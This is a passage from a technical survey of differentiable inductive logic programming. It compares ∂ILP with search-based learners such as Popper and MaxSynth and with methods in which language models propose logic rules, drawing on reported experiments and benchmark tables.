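The network therefore predicts as well as the benchmark, but its printed program is clearly worse. Most of the program's mistakes are facts it fails to derive. If two rules each derive a fact with a weight of 0.4, the network gives the fact a value of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 and counts it as true, but the program drops both rules. With 300 examples and 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the network made no mistakes, but the program got 5 per cent wrong. On a tree-shaped set of animal categories, where only one rule leads to each category, the gap nearly disappeared.

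In a further test, Tiwari and colleagues restarted training 30 times for each of 20 targets with clean labels. The network found rules with the correct meaning in 99.8 per cent of the runs, but the 30 runs for each target produced 29 different sets of rules on average. Redundancy did not stop gradient descent from finding the right answer in this test, but nothing in training favoured one way of writing that answer over another. ∂ILP may have less of this problem, since its successful runs on clean data settle on one pair of rules per predicate.

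### Gradient descent against constraint solvers

A failed run could mean that the problem is hard for any method. Checking this requires giving the same problem to different methods, as Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) did in *TerpreT*. TerpreT is a language for describing how a program runs while leaving parts of the program blank. From one description, it can fill in the blanks using gradient descent, linear programming, or either of two constraint solvers, Z3 and Sketch.

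Their introductory example is a row of five cells, each containing 0 or 1. A table of four unknown bits determines each later cell from the two before it. The task is to find a table that produces the given last cell from the given first two. Gradient descent replaces each unknown bit with a probability and adjusts it, much as ∂ILP does with its rules. Z3 receives the same problem as a logical formula and looks for bits that make it true.

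Gaunt and colleagues compared gradient descent, linear programming and constraint solvers on Turing machines, Boolean circuits, a simple assembly language and a language with branches and loops. The constraint solvers did far better than the other two. Gaunt and colleagues also built a simple problem that linear programming and the constraint solvers solve easily but gradient descent does not, and proved that its number of local optima grows exponentially. Adding random noise to the gradients helped considerably on that problem but did not change the overall ranking.

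The comparison is ten years old and didn't use ILP tasks, so it doesn't show how ∂ILP would perform against a modern solver. It does suggest that many of the failures come from the search method, because the solvers had the same blanks to fill and the same examples. However, one wrong label can leave a solver that must satisfy every example with no solution.

Gaunt and colleagues also found that gradient descent seemed to work best when the program had more adjustable parts than it needed. Similarly, Evans and Grefenstette's smaller design, with one weight per rule, got stuck more often than their larger one, with a weight for every pair of rules.

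### Restarting, or adding more helpers

Evans and Grefenstette's remedy is to train many times, for example 100, and keep the run with the lowest training loss. If 10 per cent of runs succeed, as for Fizz, 29 runs give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, and 100 runs make failure very unlikely. They argue that choosing by training loss is safe because ∂ILP's rules must hold for all objects, so a program that fits the examples will probably be correct on new ones. They also propose searching for starting weights from which the probabilities quickly settle on a few rules, but they did not try this.

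Restarting becomes expensive when success is rarer. Purgał and colleagues tested divisibility by 6 with different numbers of templates, each of which defines one predicate:

| Templates | Runs | Correct programs | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 0% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| 50 | 100 | 60% | 65% |

This task needs at least three templates, and five are enough to avoid two-argument helpers. Purgał and colleagues estimate that matching one run with 50 templates would take about 5,000 runs with three or 750 with five. They do not compare running times, and a run with more templates takes longer. But even if running time grew with the square of the number of templates, one run with 50 would take as long as 100 runs with five, so it would still be the better choice.

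Extra templates provide more attempts and also give the helpers more ways to combine. If 50 templates worked only as ten separate groups of five, each with a 0.13 per cent chance of success, training would succeed only about 1.3 per cent of the time. But any five of the 50 can work together, which allows about 2.1 million combinations, and a helper that happens to start near a useful definition can combine with any of the others. This is probably a large part of why the method works.

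To fit so many templates in memory, Purgał and colleagues gave each possible body atom its own weight instead of weighting whole pairs of rules. With 150 templates, their system produced correct programs more often than their version of ∂ILP on 13 of 17 tasks, although ∂ILP did not fit in memory on two of those 13. The success rate rose from 70 to 92 per cent on "even" and from zero to 25 per cent on list length. The change lowered the success rate on two simple tasks, from 100 to 30 per cent on "less than or equal" and from 84 to 17 per cent on list membership. For both of these tasks, ∂ILP can store every possible program in one table of weights, so its training comes close to trying them all.

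Choosing a run by its training loss is also less reliable with the larger system. For *grandparent*, 92 per cent of its printed programs were correct on the training examples, but only 38 per cent were correct on new ones. The figures were 98 and 40 per cent for whether two nodes are connected, and 90 and 19 per cent for whether a node is on a cycle. In Purgał and colleagues' runs of ∂ILP, by contrast, almost every program that fitted the training data also worked on new data. With 150 templates, a program can fit the training examples by accident, so choosing among runs requires a separate set of labelled examples.

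## Do these systems do better than rule learners that search?

Many ILP systems use no gradients and instead test candidate programs one after another or pass the whole problem to a logic solver. They produce the same kind of rules as ∂ILP, so they are the obvious systems to compare it with. They have also improved a great deal since ∂ILP appeared.

### How search-based learners work

Metagol starts from metarules, the rule patterns with blanks for the predicates, and looks for predicates to fill the blanks. When the known predicates are not enough, it invents one. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues give the example of dropping the first four elements of a list, where tail(X,Z) means that Z is the list X without its first element. Using only the chain metarule, Metagol learns this program, shown here with clearer names:

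    drop4(X,Y) ← drop2(X,Z), drop2(Z,Y)
    drop2(X,Y) ← tail(X,Z), tail(Z,Y)

The invented *drop2* drops two elements, so applying it twice drops four. Metagol can also learn recursive rules if someone supplies a recursive metarule, such as P(A,B) ← Q(A,C), P(C,B). Like ∂ILP, it can't find a program whose rules fit none of its patterns.

Popper, which Cropper and Morel introduced in 2020, needs no metarules. The user lists the predicates that may appear in heads and bodies, and limits the number of variables, atoms and rules. Popper then generates a program and tests it on the examples. If the program fails, Popper works out which other programs must fail too.

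Cropper and Morel illustrate this with the task of finding the last element of a list, starting from eight candidate programs. The positive examples are that *laura* ends in *a* and *penelope* in *e*. The negative examples are that *emma* ends in *m* and *james* in *e*. Popper first tries

    last(A,B) ← head(A,B)

where head(A,B) means that B is the first element of A. This program derives neither positive example, so it is too specific. Adding atoms to the body can only make it derive less, and Popper therefore discards two other candidates that do so. Next it tries

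    last(A,B) ← tail(A,C), head(C,B)

which picks the second letter. That happens to be right for *laura* and *penelope*, but the program also derives that *emma* ends in *m*, so it is too general. Adding rules can only make a program derive more, which eliminates two more candidates. The third program that Popper tries reverses the list and takes the first element, and it passes.

Popper stores each failure as a constraint on the programs it may generate later. For the second-letter rule, the constraint against more general programs looks like this, in slightly simplified notation:

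    included(R,id) ← head_literal(R,last,2,(V0,V1)),
                     body_literal(R,tail,2,(V0,V2)),
                     body_literal(R,head,2,(V2,V1)),
                     V0 ≠ V1, V0 ≠ V2, V1 ≠ V2
    ← included(R,id), size(R,2)

The first statement matches the failed rule inside any program. R is the rule's position in the program, the 2 after each predicate is its number of arguments, and V0, V1 and V2 are the rule's variables. The second statement has no head, so its body must never be true. It bans every program containing a rule with these two body atoms and no others. A rule that adds a third atom is still allowed, because that atom might exclude *emma*.

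In the "even" problem, with up to 11,988 possible rules and at most three rules per program, a constraint that bans a single rule removes about 72 million programs. Gradient descent has no equivalent step, because a high loss at one setting of the weights doesn't prove that any other setting is wrong.

Unlike ∂ILP, Popper also does not list all the possible rules in advance, and one of Cropper and Morel's experiments had about 10¹⁶ of them. It tests programs with an ordinary logic interpreter instead of a table of ground atoms, so it can work with infinite domains. However, the original version could not invent predicates, and it accepted only programs that fit every label.

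### Results on clean data

Evans and Grefenstette ran ∂ILP and Metagol on the same 20 small tasks, with a limit of 24 hours on a standard workstation. ∂ILP solved all 20, though on some tasks, such as Fizz, only a few random starts succeeded. Metagol solved 17. It failed to learn rules for whether two people are related, whether two nodes are connected and whether a node lies on a cycle.

In all three cases, Metagol got stuck in an infinite loop because a recursive metarule kept following a cycle in the data. This flaw comes from how Metagol runs programs, and not every search-based learner has it. Popper, for example, stops any test that runs too long.

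Metagol could also solve problems that ∂ILP could not attempt, such as a chess strategy that needs relations with three arguments and a plan for a robot waiter that would have taken ∂ILP too much memory. Evans and Grefenstette add that the 20 tasks don't allow a like-for-like comparison, because the two systems need different kinds of template.

In *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran five systems on four small tasks without noise. The table gives the average learning time in seconds, or "failed" where the accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Accuracy was 100 per cent for every other entry.

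| Task | Popper | Metagol | Aleph | ∂ILP | dNL-ILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.2 | failed | failed | 1,333 | 10 |
| Member of a list | 3.0 | 0.02 | failed | 849 | 8 |
| Grandparent | 3.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1,098 | 17 |
| Undirected edge | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.02 | 469 | 12 |

Popper was between about 110 and 1,100 times as fast as ∂ILP, but only three to nine times as fast as dNL-ILP, which is also trained by gradient descent. Most of ∂ILP's slowness therefore comes from its design, not from gradient training itself.

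The accuracies call for some caution. Metagol had solved "even" in the earlier comparison but failed here, possibly because the metarules that Zhang and colleagues list all have heads with two arguments and so can't express a property of a single number. ∂ILP's perfect score on "even" over ten repeats is also surprising, since only 48.5 per cent of Evans and Grefenstette's runs succeeded on this version of the task. At that rate, ten successes in a row would happen about once in 1,400 attempts. Perhaps Zhang and colleagues restarted failed runs.

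Search has its own weakness in learning long programs. In another of their tests, the program had to move a robot a fixed number of steps to the right, with one body atom per step. The longest program Popper learned had five steps and took it 16 seconds, whereas Aleph and Metagol needed less than a second.

### Does learning from wrong labels require gradients?

Evans and Grefenstette claim that ∂ILP can learn from wrong labels and traditional ILP can't. To test this, they flipped the labels of some positive and some negative examples and kept these wrong labels throughout training. The table gives the mean squared error on test data.

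| Task | 10% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 0.000 | 0.117 |
| Less than | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Member of a list | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| Son | 0.065 | 0.171 |
| Connectedness | 0.005 | 0.079 |
| Undirected edge | 0.000 | 0.007 |

If every prediction were exactly 0 or 1, an error of 0.117 would mean that about 12 per cent of predictions were wrong. Evans and Grefenstette write that, with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, ∂ILP still found a perfect answer on five of the six tasks, but their table shows zero error on only four.

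These six tasks are also easy, since ∂ILP solves all of them from every random start when the labels are correct. Only *son* needs an invented predicate, and it has the largest error at both noise levels. The experiment doesn't show how ∂ILP would cope with noise on Fizz or "even". Evans and Grefenstette showed that ∂ILP tolerates some noise, but they ran no search-based learner on the mislabelled data, so they didn't show that search can't tolerate it.

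*Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2023) calls the criticism that ILP can't handle noise "unfounded", because most ILP systems can. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) makes the same point and presents a search-based learner that lets the user state how much noise to expect.

However, Hocquette and colleagues concede that the older noise-tolerant systems struggled with recursion and did not invent predicates, while most of the newer systems that could learn recursive programs required every label to be right. They name ∂ILP as one of two exceptions. The other, a noise-tolerant version of Popper from *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022), could learn only small programs. When ∂ILP appeared, it therefore had an advantage on tasks that combined recursion with wrong labels, provided that a few short rules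 were enough.

### MaxSynth: paying for rules and for mistakes

Hocquette and colleagues built MaxSynth to remove that advantage. It extends Popper, but instead of requiring a perfect fit it looks for the program with the lowest cost:

    cost = atoms in the program + false positives + false negatives

This is a form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, under which the best explanation is the one that is shortest when written down together with its exceptions.

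MaxSynth looks for the program with the smallest total of atoms and misclassified examples. In the "even" problem with the numbers 0 to 10, an empty program derives nothing, so it misses all six positive examples and its total is 6. The shortest correct program has two rules and six atoms, counting the heads, so its total is also 6 and the two programs tie. With the numbers 0 to 20, the empty program's total rises to 11 and the correct program's stays at 6.

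Suppose someone mislabels 3 as even. The correct program's cost rises to 7 because it now has one false negative. A special rule for 3 would remove that error but add at least two atoms, so MaxSynth leaves the mislabeled example unexplained. It tolerates noise entirely through its cost function, without gradients.

MaxSynth collects small programs that derive at least one positive example, even if they also derive negative ones. A solver then picks the combination with the lowest total of atoms and mistakes. MaxSynth can't use Popper's constraints, since a program that makes a mistake may still be part of the best answer, but it can still rule out programs that would make the total too high. For example, if a program derives three positive examples, MaxSynth discards every more specific version with more than three atoms, because leaving those examples unexplained would add less to the total.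 On one game with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, such constraints cut the number of programs it had to consider from 21,025 to 136 and the learning time from 109 seconds to 2.

Hocquette and colleagues prove that MaxSynth returns a program with the lowest possible cost if the search finishes. They compared it with Popper and Aleph on 42 tasks, with a 20-minute limit. The table gives test accuracy on five of these tasks with 0, 10 and 20 per cent of the training labels wrong.

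| Problem | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 52, 52 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Puzzle game Zendo, fourth rule | 98, 96, 94 | 99, 81, 74 | 99, 82, 77 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 63, 59 | 100, 73, 50 |
| The game "buttons" | 80, 79, 77 | 100, 79, 63 | 100, 50, 50 |
| The game "minimal decay" | 75, 65, 58 | 100, 76, 68 | 100, 85, 73 |

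MaxSynth scored 100 per cent on all four recursive list tasks at every noise level in the table, although it usually ran out of time before it could prove that its program was optimal. With 30 per cent of the labels wrong, it still scored above 90 per cent on rock, paper, scissors, while Popper and Aleph scored below 55 per cent.

Popper is a weak baseline on noisy data because it must exclude every negative example, so the program it learns may cover few positive ones. Aleph is the fairer comparison, though Hocquette and colleagues used its default scoring, which ignores program length, and they acknowledge that tuning might improve its results. On one real dataset, about the toxicity of Alzheimer's drugs, Aleph scored 83 per cent and MaxSynth 74.

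The results for "minimal decay" show that preferring short programs can reduce accuracy. With correct labels, Popper found an 11-atom program that was always right. MaxSynth treated two correct training examples as noise and chose a five-atom program that got them wrong, for a combined score of 7 (atoms plus mistakes). That program was right only 75 per cent of the time on test data.

So the claim that learning from wrong labels requires gradient descent no longer holds, and it was too strong when Evans and Grefenstette made it. It is harder to judge whether MaxSynth tolerates more noise than ∂ILP. Hocquette and colleagues measured accuracy on different tasks, and they did not run ∂ILP because listing every possible rule was infeasible on their datasets. But MaxSynth's perfect scores on recursive programs with 20 per cent of the labels wrong are at least as impressive as any result in ∂ILP's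 noise experiment.

Data can be noisy in ways other than wrong labels, and gradient learners keep an advantage when the input itself is uncertain. ∂ILP can use a fact that is 80 per cent likely to be true, whereas MaxSynth treats its background facts as certain.

### Larger and applied data

Rule learners trained by gradient descent have not shown a clear advantage on larger or more varied data either. AnyBURL beat Neural LP and DRUM on knowledge graphs, and RIPPER did about as well as γILP on Kandinsky patterns.

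Comparing scores from different papers can mislead, even when the data come from the same field. ANDRE was 97 per cent accurate on Alzheimer's drugs and MaxSynth was 63 to 76 per cent accurate on four such tasks, but ANDRE's best rule only reversed a known answer, so the gap does not show that ANDRE learns better rules.

*Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Fraud Detection* (Wolfson and Acar, 2024) compares ∂ILP with a decision tree, which classifies a payment through a series of yes-or-no questions, and with Deep Symbolic Classification, which searches for a formula. The comparison uses PaySim, a simulated set of 6.3 million payments, of which about 0.13 per cent are fraudulent.

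∂ILP can't use numbers such as the amount of a payment, so someone has to turn them into true-or-false facts. Wolfson and Acar took the cut-off points from the two competing methods. Memory limits also forced them to train ∂ILP on samples of 200 or 1,010 payments. In most runs, it learned a rule that amounts to

    isFraud(X) ← external_dest(X), type_TRANSFER(X)

In words, a payment is fraudulent if it is a transfer to a destination flagged as external. The table compares a run that found this rule with the other methods on the test data. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of frauds the method catches.

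| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∂ILP | 0.973 | 0.501 | 0.662 |
| Decision tree | 0.971 | 0.665 | 0.789 |
| Deep Symbolic Classification | 0.984 | 0.501 | 0.664 |

Both ∂ILP and the tree rarely raise false alarms, but ∂ILP misses half the frauds and the tree misses a third. Wolfson and Acar point out that ∂ILP's rule is more compact and that ∂ILP might have done better with more data, though a method that can't use the available data is at a disadvantage in practice.

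One run did much worse. On a sample of 100 fraudulent and 100 ordinary payments, prepared with the tree's cut-off points, ∂ILP learned that unusually large payments to external destinations are fraudulent. This rule caught only 8 per cent of the frauds in the sample. The transfer rule, which is just as short, caught 43 per cent of the frauds in other training runs with the same balance. Wolfson and Acar recommend adding negated facts to the data, and the run that included them found the transfer rule. But that rule contains no negation, so the first run may have missed it because training got stuck, not because the data lacked negated facts.

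The best case for ∂ILP in this study is recursion, which a decision tree cannot express. From four facts and nine positive examples, ∂ILP learned that two people are "fraudsters" if a fraudulent payment links them directly, or if one of them received a fraudulent payment from someone already linked to the other:

    fraudsters(X,Y) ← fraud(X,Y)
    fraudsters(X,Y) ← fraud(Z,Y), fraudsters(Z,X)

This took 957 seconds on a supercomputer. A second task, meant to uncover chains of fraud, took 1,355 seconds and produced a non-recursive rule. Wolfson and Acar did not compare ∂ILP with Metagol or Popper, which can also learn recursive rules. They conclude that ∂ILP currently seems insufficient for real-world fraud detection.

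### Raw input without gradients

Search has become practical enough to learn how a simulated robot should stack blocks into towers, as Borys and Stepanova (2026) did with Popper in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*. Popper first learned which material belongs at each level, then used that result to learn a recursive definition of a tower, and finally learned where towers may stand.

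The training towers had two or three blocks. After Borys and Stepanova supplied the missing fact that wood belongs at the fourth level, the learned rules also worked for four-block towers. Learning and planning took a few seconds on an ordinary processor. The system needed 243 examples on average to get all the rules exactly right, or 77 when Borys and Stepanova picked the examples by hand.

They had also split the task into three parts and chosen the predicates and restrictions for each. They warn that without such help, Popper may not find a solution in a reasonable time, or at all. Popper also can't work directly with raw continuous data, such as camera pixels.

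Differentiable systems should have their clearest advantage on raw data, but Evans later took a non-differentiable approach. *Making sense of sensory input* (2019), which he wrote with four colleagues, describes the Apperception Engine. This system takes an unlabelled sequence of observations and constructs a theory in which objects persist over time and their attributes change according to general laws. It outperformed neural networks and other ILP systems on the paper's tests, and reached human performance on intelligence-test questions about continuing a sequence.

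To handle raw input, Evans and his colleagues added a binary neural network, whose weights can take only two values. Choosing these weights is a series of either-or decisions, like choosing which rules to switch on. They wrote the network in the same logical language as the rules, so a solver could find the weights and the rules together as one large problem. ∂ILP had not achieved this with gradients.

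A solver must treat every weight as another unknown, which probably limits the method to networks far smaller than an ordinary image classifier. According to *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020), the Apperception Engine can build much larger programs than ILASP, another search-based learner, and using some of Popper's techniques should let it handle much larger and harder problems.

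## What changes when a language model proposes the rules?

Popper's generate-and-test cycle can use programs from any source, including a large language model that writes them as text. Gradient descent trained the language model beforehand on large amounts of text and code, but no gradient passes through the logic. A logic engine runs each program on the examples and reports which examples the program gets wrong. This method doesn't need partial truth values or a table of groundings kept in memory for training.

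### ALBI: a language model inside Popper's loop

In *ALBI* (November 2026), Benterki, Vain and colleagues replace Popper's program generator with a language model. The tester is still Prolog, a standard language for running logic programs. Each round goes as follows:

1. The prompt lists the predicates the model may use, all the background knowledge and all the labelled examples. It asks for three programs: a simple one, a more specific one and one with a different structure.
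2. Prolog runs each program on the examples, and ALBI picks the one with the highest score.
3. If that program gets every example right, ALBI asks the model for shorter versions, checks them in Prolog and stops.
4. If it derives some positive examples and no negative ones, ALBI keeps its good rules, removes the positive examples they cover and starts a new round on the rest.
5. Otherwise, the next prompt tells the model whether the program was too general, too specific or invalid, and shows some of the examples it got wrong.

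The score strongly favours programs that derive no negative examples. Such a program scores 100 plus the percentage of positive examples it derives. Any other program scores its F1 divided by one plus the number of negative examples it derives. For the numbers 0 to 10, a program with only the zero rule derives one of the six even numbers and scores 116. A program that makes every number even has an F1 of 0.71 and derives five negative examples, so it scores 0.12.

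Step 4 suits rules that work independently, but it can hinder recursion. ALBI's published algorithm tests new programs without the rules it has already kept. After it keeps the zero rule, the recursive rule for "even" would derive nothing when tested, unless the model wrote the zero rule again.

Popper's constraints provably exclude programs that must fail, while the language model in ALBI may not follow the feedback it receives. If ALBI finds no correct program in its 20 rounds, one may still exist.

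Benterki and colleagues tested ALBI on 30 tasks from Popper's benchmark suite: ten on writing small programs, nine on the rules of games, three on the puzzle game Zendo, three on robots and five others. The tasks are small, because every fact has to fit in the prompt, and the learned programs average fewer than three rules and between six and nine atoms in total. The labels contain no errors. In a second test, they replaced every predicate name with a meaningless one such as *p1*.

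| System | Tasks solved | Average rounds, original names | Average rounds, meaningless names | Average time, original names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 30 of 30 | 6.8 | not tested | 82 s |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 s |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 30 of 30 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 s |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 30 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 s |

ALBI needs fewer rounds than Popper, but the counts are not comparable because each ALBI round covers three programs and a long stretch of reasoning by the model. Popper was 4 to 20 times as fast overall. One task took Popper 1,186 seconds, nearly half of its total time, while ALBI needed only one or two rounds for it. Popper averaged about 44 seconds on the other 29 tasks.

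ALBI's advantage over Popper is that it needs less guidance. Popper also received the type of each argument and limits on the number of variables, atoms and rules, while ALBI worked without these. ALBI's language models also used parts of Prolog that the task descriptions do not mention. On one Zendo task, ALBI wrote a two-rule program in four rounds by using "not equal", while Popper, which did not have "not equal" available, needed 26 rounds.

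### Induction or recall?

All three models still solved every task when the predicates had meaningless names, but they took 1.36 to 1.67 times as many rounds. This is good evidence that they don't simply guess a rule from a word such as *parent*. Renaming also made some programs longer. On the same Zendo task, the program grew from two rules to seven and took 11 rounds. For one game, Gemini's program grew from 8 atoms to 18. A task counts as solved if the program fits the given examples, so a longer program may fit them case by case and do worse on new ones.

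Renaming also leaves the structure of a task intact, so a model that saw these public tasks in training could recognise one from the pattern of its facts. Benterki and colleagues accept that the training data may include material on ILP, and treat this knowledge as a benefit of the method. That view is reasonable for someone who wants a working program, but any such knowledge makes the 100 per cent success rate weaker evidence that the models can learn an unfamiliar rule.

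Newly generated tasks are a better test of induction. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, built a benchmark of 19,000 of them, SLR-Bench. A program first creates a hidden rule, then generates trains and labels each one eastbound or westbound according to the rule. One of the easiest rules is that a train is eastbound if it has a long car:

    eastbound(T) ← has_car(T,C), car_len(C,long)

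Difficulty rises over 20 levels. The first has two trains and a rule with one condition, while the last has 32 trains, each with five or six cars, and a rule with five conditions. Some of the harder rules involve counting, arithmetic or recursion. A model gets one attempt at each of 1,000 test tasks, and any rule counts as correct if it separates the trains correctly when run in Prolog. The table shows the percentage solved in each group of five levels, with the total cost, as of 2025.

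| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 90 | 72 | 46 | $103 |
| o3 | 99 | 93 | 74 | 45 | $207 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 29 | 2 | 0 | $20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 7 | 0 | 0 | $0.14 |

The best two models solve nearly half of the hard-level tasks in Helff and colleagues' table, although the paper's text states that no model succeeds at those levels. GPT-5 was the newest leading model they tested, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do in late 2026. The scores also can't be compared directly with ALBI's, because ALBI used newer models, prompted them for three programs at a time and gave them feedback.

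They also found that one model's accuracy fell from 96 per cent on its shortest answers to zero on its longest, and concluded that long reasoning tends to go wrong. But harder tasks require longer answers, so task difficulty could explain much of the drop.

Models can also be trained on the benchmark. After training on the correct rules for the basic, easy and medium levels, Llama 3.1 8B solved 54 per cent of the easy tasks and 18 per cent of the medium ones. In another experiment, a small model was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on Prolog's check of each rule. In this setup, gradients adjust the model that writes the rules, as with RNNLogic's generator, while the logic stays exact. The reinforcement learning stopped at level 7 because the rewards collapsed.

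*Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs*, by de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), examines which kinds of theory are hard for language models to learn. It uses 105 artificial datasets, typically with 50 to 70 facts and predicates named *p0*, *p1* and so on. A language model writes a theory, Prolog reports its mistakes, and the model revises it up to four times. The models had the most trouble following long chains of rules, in which each rule's conclusion feeds into the next. Popper solved these consistently. Noise also caused difficulty, and GPT-4o's F1 on branching sets of rules fell from 0.75 to 0.22 when the settings for noise and missing data rose from 0.1 to 0.3.

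These models date from 2024 or earlier, and ALBI's results on renamed predicates suggest that newer ones do much better, at least without noise. De Souza and colleagues also deleted recursive rules from the models' answers before scoring them, so they did not test whether the models could learn recursion.

In their experiments, feedback stopped helping after about three rounds. The kind of feedback may matter, since *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) found that well-chosen counterexamples helped models learn regular expressions (patterns for matching text) substantially better. Grouping similar counterexamples helped most.

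Even new tasks don't completely rule out recall. *What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?* (2026) tests models on newly constructed families of problems in probability and combinatorics, but notes that the proofs use textbook techniques, which a model may remember.

### Writing the language bias

A language model can also write the language bias, which a person usually writes, and leave the induction to a symbolic learner. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2025) starts from plain descriptions such as "Shoe_001 is a black formal shoe made of leather". One language model, the Actor, reads a few descriptions and proposes predicates, their argument types and limits on rule length. A second, the Critic, looks for missing or redundant predicates and formal errors, and the two alternate for up to five rounds. A third model then translates every description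 into facts such as leather(shoe_001), and MaxSynth learns the rules.

In one rule the pipeline learned for Zendo, an arrangement is positive if a small blue piece touches a red one. The table compares this pipeline with two methods in which language models write the hypotheses themselves. The ranges cover four models from 2024 and 2025. Ten per cent of the training labels were wrong.

| Method | Accuracy on Shoes | Accuracy on Zendo |
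|---|---|---|
| Model-written bias with MaxSynth | 88% | 77–81% |
| Iterative Hypothesis Refinement | 95–98% | 47–60% |
| HypoGeniC | 52–83% | 47–73% |

The symbolic learner helps on Zendo, where the rules concern relations between pieces. On Shoes, where each rule only lists properties of a single shoe, Iterative Hypothesis Refinement did better with three of the four models and produced no result with the fourth. The test sets are also small. With GPT-4o, the pipeline's lead over HypoGeniC on Zendo is about two examples out of 60.

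The pipeline's accuracy hardly depends on which language model it uses, probably because MaxSynth does the induction in every case. But Yang and colleagues produced the descriptions by inserting logical facts into sentence templates, so a suitable set of predicates could be recovered from them. Real reports may not translate into predicates as easily, and MaxSynth can't learn a rule that needs a predicate the Actor left out.

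### Filling gaps in an existing theory

A third use is to extend rules that a person has already written. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (June 2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, work with systems that answer questions about pictures. One part of such a system turns the picture into facts, another turns the question into a series of steps, and a hand-written set of 56 to 72 rules carries out the steps. For a question about small objects, one of the rules is

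    state(T+1,ID) ← filter_small(T), state(T,ID), has_size(ID,small)

which keeps only the small objects for the next step.

In the experiments, every rule that mentions one predicate is deleted, and a language model is asked to restore what is missing. When the remaining rules give a wrong answer, the model proposes several repairs. A solver checks each one, sends errors back for correction, and accepts a repair only if it also gives the right answers to the questions used earlier. The last check helps catch new rules that conflict with old ones. In one illustration, a faulty rule made the system answer both "yes" and "no" to a question about a lobster.

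With Gemini-3 Pro, the strongest model tested, average accuracy was 99.9 per cent on real photographs, 100 per cent on pictures of simple shapes and 98.5 per cent on maps of transit networks. With LLaMA 3 70B, it was 88, 94 and 87 per cent respectively. LLaMA produced no useful rules for most of the transit predicates, many of which require recursion, for example to find the shortest path between two stations.

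Some of the repairs were easy because the remaining rules showed the pattern. A model could restore *filter_large* by copying the rule for *filter_small* and changing two words. A harder test required new predicates, such as whether one object is between two others. GPT-4o scored about 97 per cent on that predicate and 100 per cent on three others.

Gemini needed fewer than three examples on average for the photographs and for the transit maps. So few examples can't determine a rule for shortest paths, so the model must rely largely on its prior knowledge of the phrase "shortest path". Eiter and colleagues describe their method as drawing out knowledge that the model already has, not as learning. They did not test it with meaningless names. The models often wrote more rules than necessary. For one predicate, an automatic clean-up removed about nine of GPT-4o's rules on average without changing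 the answers on a sample of questions.

### Should foundation models replace joint training?

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein and Naik, 2025) argues that training neural networks together with symbolic programs has stayed limited to simple problems, and that its demands on compute, data and programs lead to poor generalization. Foundation models are large models trained once on broad data that can then handle many tasks through prompts. The paper recommends prompting a foundation model and adding symbolic programs where the model is unreliable.

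This argument has a lot of support. ∂ILP is limited by memory and some of its runs fail, while networks trained through known rules can learn reasoning shortcuts. ALBI needs no templates or restarts, and the system for photographs that Eiter and colleagues extended recognises objects using pretrained models without further training.

One drawback is that nobody can see why a language model proposed a particular rule. This does little harm when the examples can expose a wrong rule, since anyone can run the program on them. It matters more when they cannot, as in one of ALBI's tasks, which has no negative examples. The task was to learn a standard method for working out what the pointers in a computer program can refer to. Gemini wrote the four textbook rules at the first attempt, while Popper found a program that fits the data by coincidence and would fail on larger inputs. GPT 5.4 Pro also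 had a correct rule, but then shortened it into a wrong one that still passed every test. Gemini got the right answer from prior knowledge, and the examples could not distinguish it from the wrong ones.

ALBI is also limited in scale because it puts all the facts into the prompt, which would be impractical for a knowledge graph with hundreds of thousands of facts. Benterki and colleagues leave large tasks, noisy labels and predicate invention to future work, although ∂ILP could already invent predicates and tolerate some wrong labels in 2017.

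The largest gap is in perception, since none of these systems uses reasoning errors to improve a network's perception. Pretrained models make this gap less important for everyday objects, but they are not always reliable even on simple pictures. GPT-5 did worse than guessing on the Kandinsky task about red objects, although the task required working out the rule as well as recognizing the shapes. For unfamiliar data, such as recordings from a new instrument, there may be no suitable pretrained model, and the concepts may not have names yet.

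A compromise is to let a language model write the logic and then train a network by backpropagating through it. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (October 2026), Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues give a language model a plain-English description and ask for a logical formula. A program converts the formula into a differentiable circuit, which sets the probability of every forbidden combination of outputs to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose the formula is that a car moves forward if the light is green and the road is clear. If the network assigns independent probabilities of 0.9 to "green", 0.9 to "clear" and 0.5 to "forward", the forbidden combination has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405. Removing it raises the probability of "forward" from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − 0.405) = 0.84.

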